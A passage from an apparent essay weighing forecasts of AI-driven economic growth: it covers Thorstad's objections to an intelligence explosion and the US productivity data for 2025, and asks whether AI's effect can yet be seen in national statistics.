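All these forecasts assume that AI keeps improving. Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that AI will improve itself until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. That is a stronger claim than that economic growth will start accelerating again, and he says the weaker economic claims deserve separate consideration. But his objections also apply to the software loop that might drive such growth.

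Computer programs have weak links too. If nine tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing and the last tenth stays the same, the program runs only ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could speed up a thousandfold at once. He also thinks that predicting a long period of accelerating growth requires unusually strong evidence, because such periods often end. His example is world population, which followed the 1960 doomsday formula for a time and then stopped following it.

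Thorstad's argument about computing power is weaker. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. It isn't obvious which scale better reflects what matters for the economy.

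The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic shows that progress there hasn't yet run into the obstacles Thorstad describes. He could fairly reply that a short period of faster progress doesn't show that progress will stay fast. He made the same objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had used Alan Turing's early work on computers as evidence for an intelligence explosion.

### Productivity in 2025

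American productivity growth picked up in 2025. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked the rise to heavy business investment in AI. The Bureau later raised the figure to 5.2%, but growth dropped to 1.8% in the fourth quarter.

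Quarterly figures vary a lot, so longer periods are more informative. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports, using the Bureau's data, that productivity was 2.1% higher on average in 2025 than in 2024, and 2.5% higher in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. Both rates are faster than the roughly 1.5% a year that followed the computer boom, but slower than growth during the boom.

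AI is unlikely to have caused most of the pickup in US productivity growth, because the pickup started too early. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it to the beginning of 2023 and puts average growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT had come out only weeks before the pickup began, and few firms could have reorganised their work around it so quickly. AI might have helped keep productivity growing fast later, but the national figures can't separate its effect from those of new equipment, changes in the workforce and the business cycle.

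Investment in AI can also raise output before AI makes anyone's work more productive. Data centre construction counts as output in the year it happens, whether or not the models run there turn out to be useful. Part of the improvement in productivity also came from a data revision, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged.

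A modest AI effect would be hard to detect anyway. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the coming decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. An effect as small as Acemoglu's would not show up in national data, and one of 0.7 points would take several years to distinguish from an ordinary upswing, since the computer boom alone raised productivity growth by more than that.

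Past technologies also had small effects at first. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity for twenty years in the middle of the nineteenth century, and then 0.38% a year for the next twenty. AI may spread faster, because companies can deliver it over the internet to computers people already own. But firms that use it still have to change how they work, as they did with electricity.

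The statistics may miss some of AI's benefits, especially when people use it for free. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised measured American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. AI could prove more valuable than websites and videos, so the statistics may miss more this time. But an economy growing by 30% a year would need far more power stations, factories and machines, which statisticians would find hard to miss.

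The slow simulation predicts almost no visible change for years, so data like those for 2025 can't be evidence against it. The fast simulation is much easier to test because it predicts growth of more than 6% a year by 2030.
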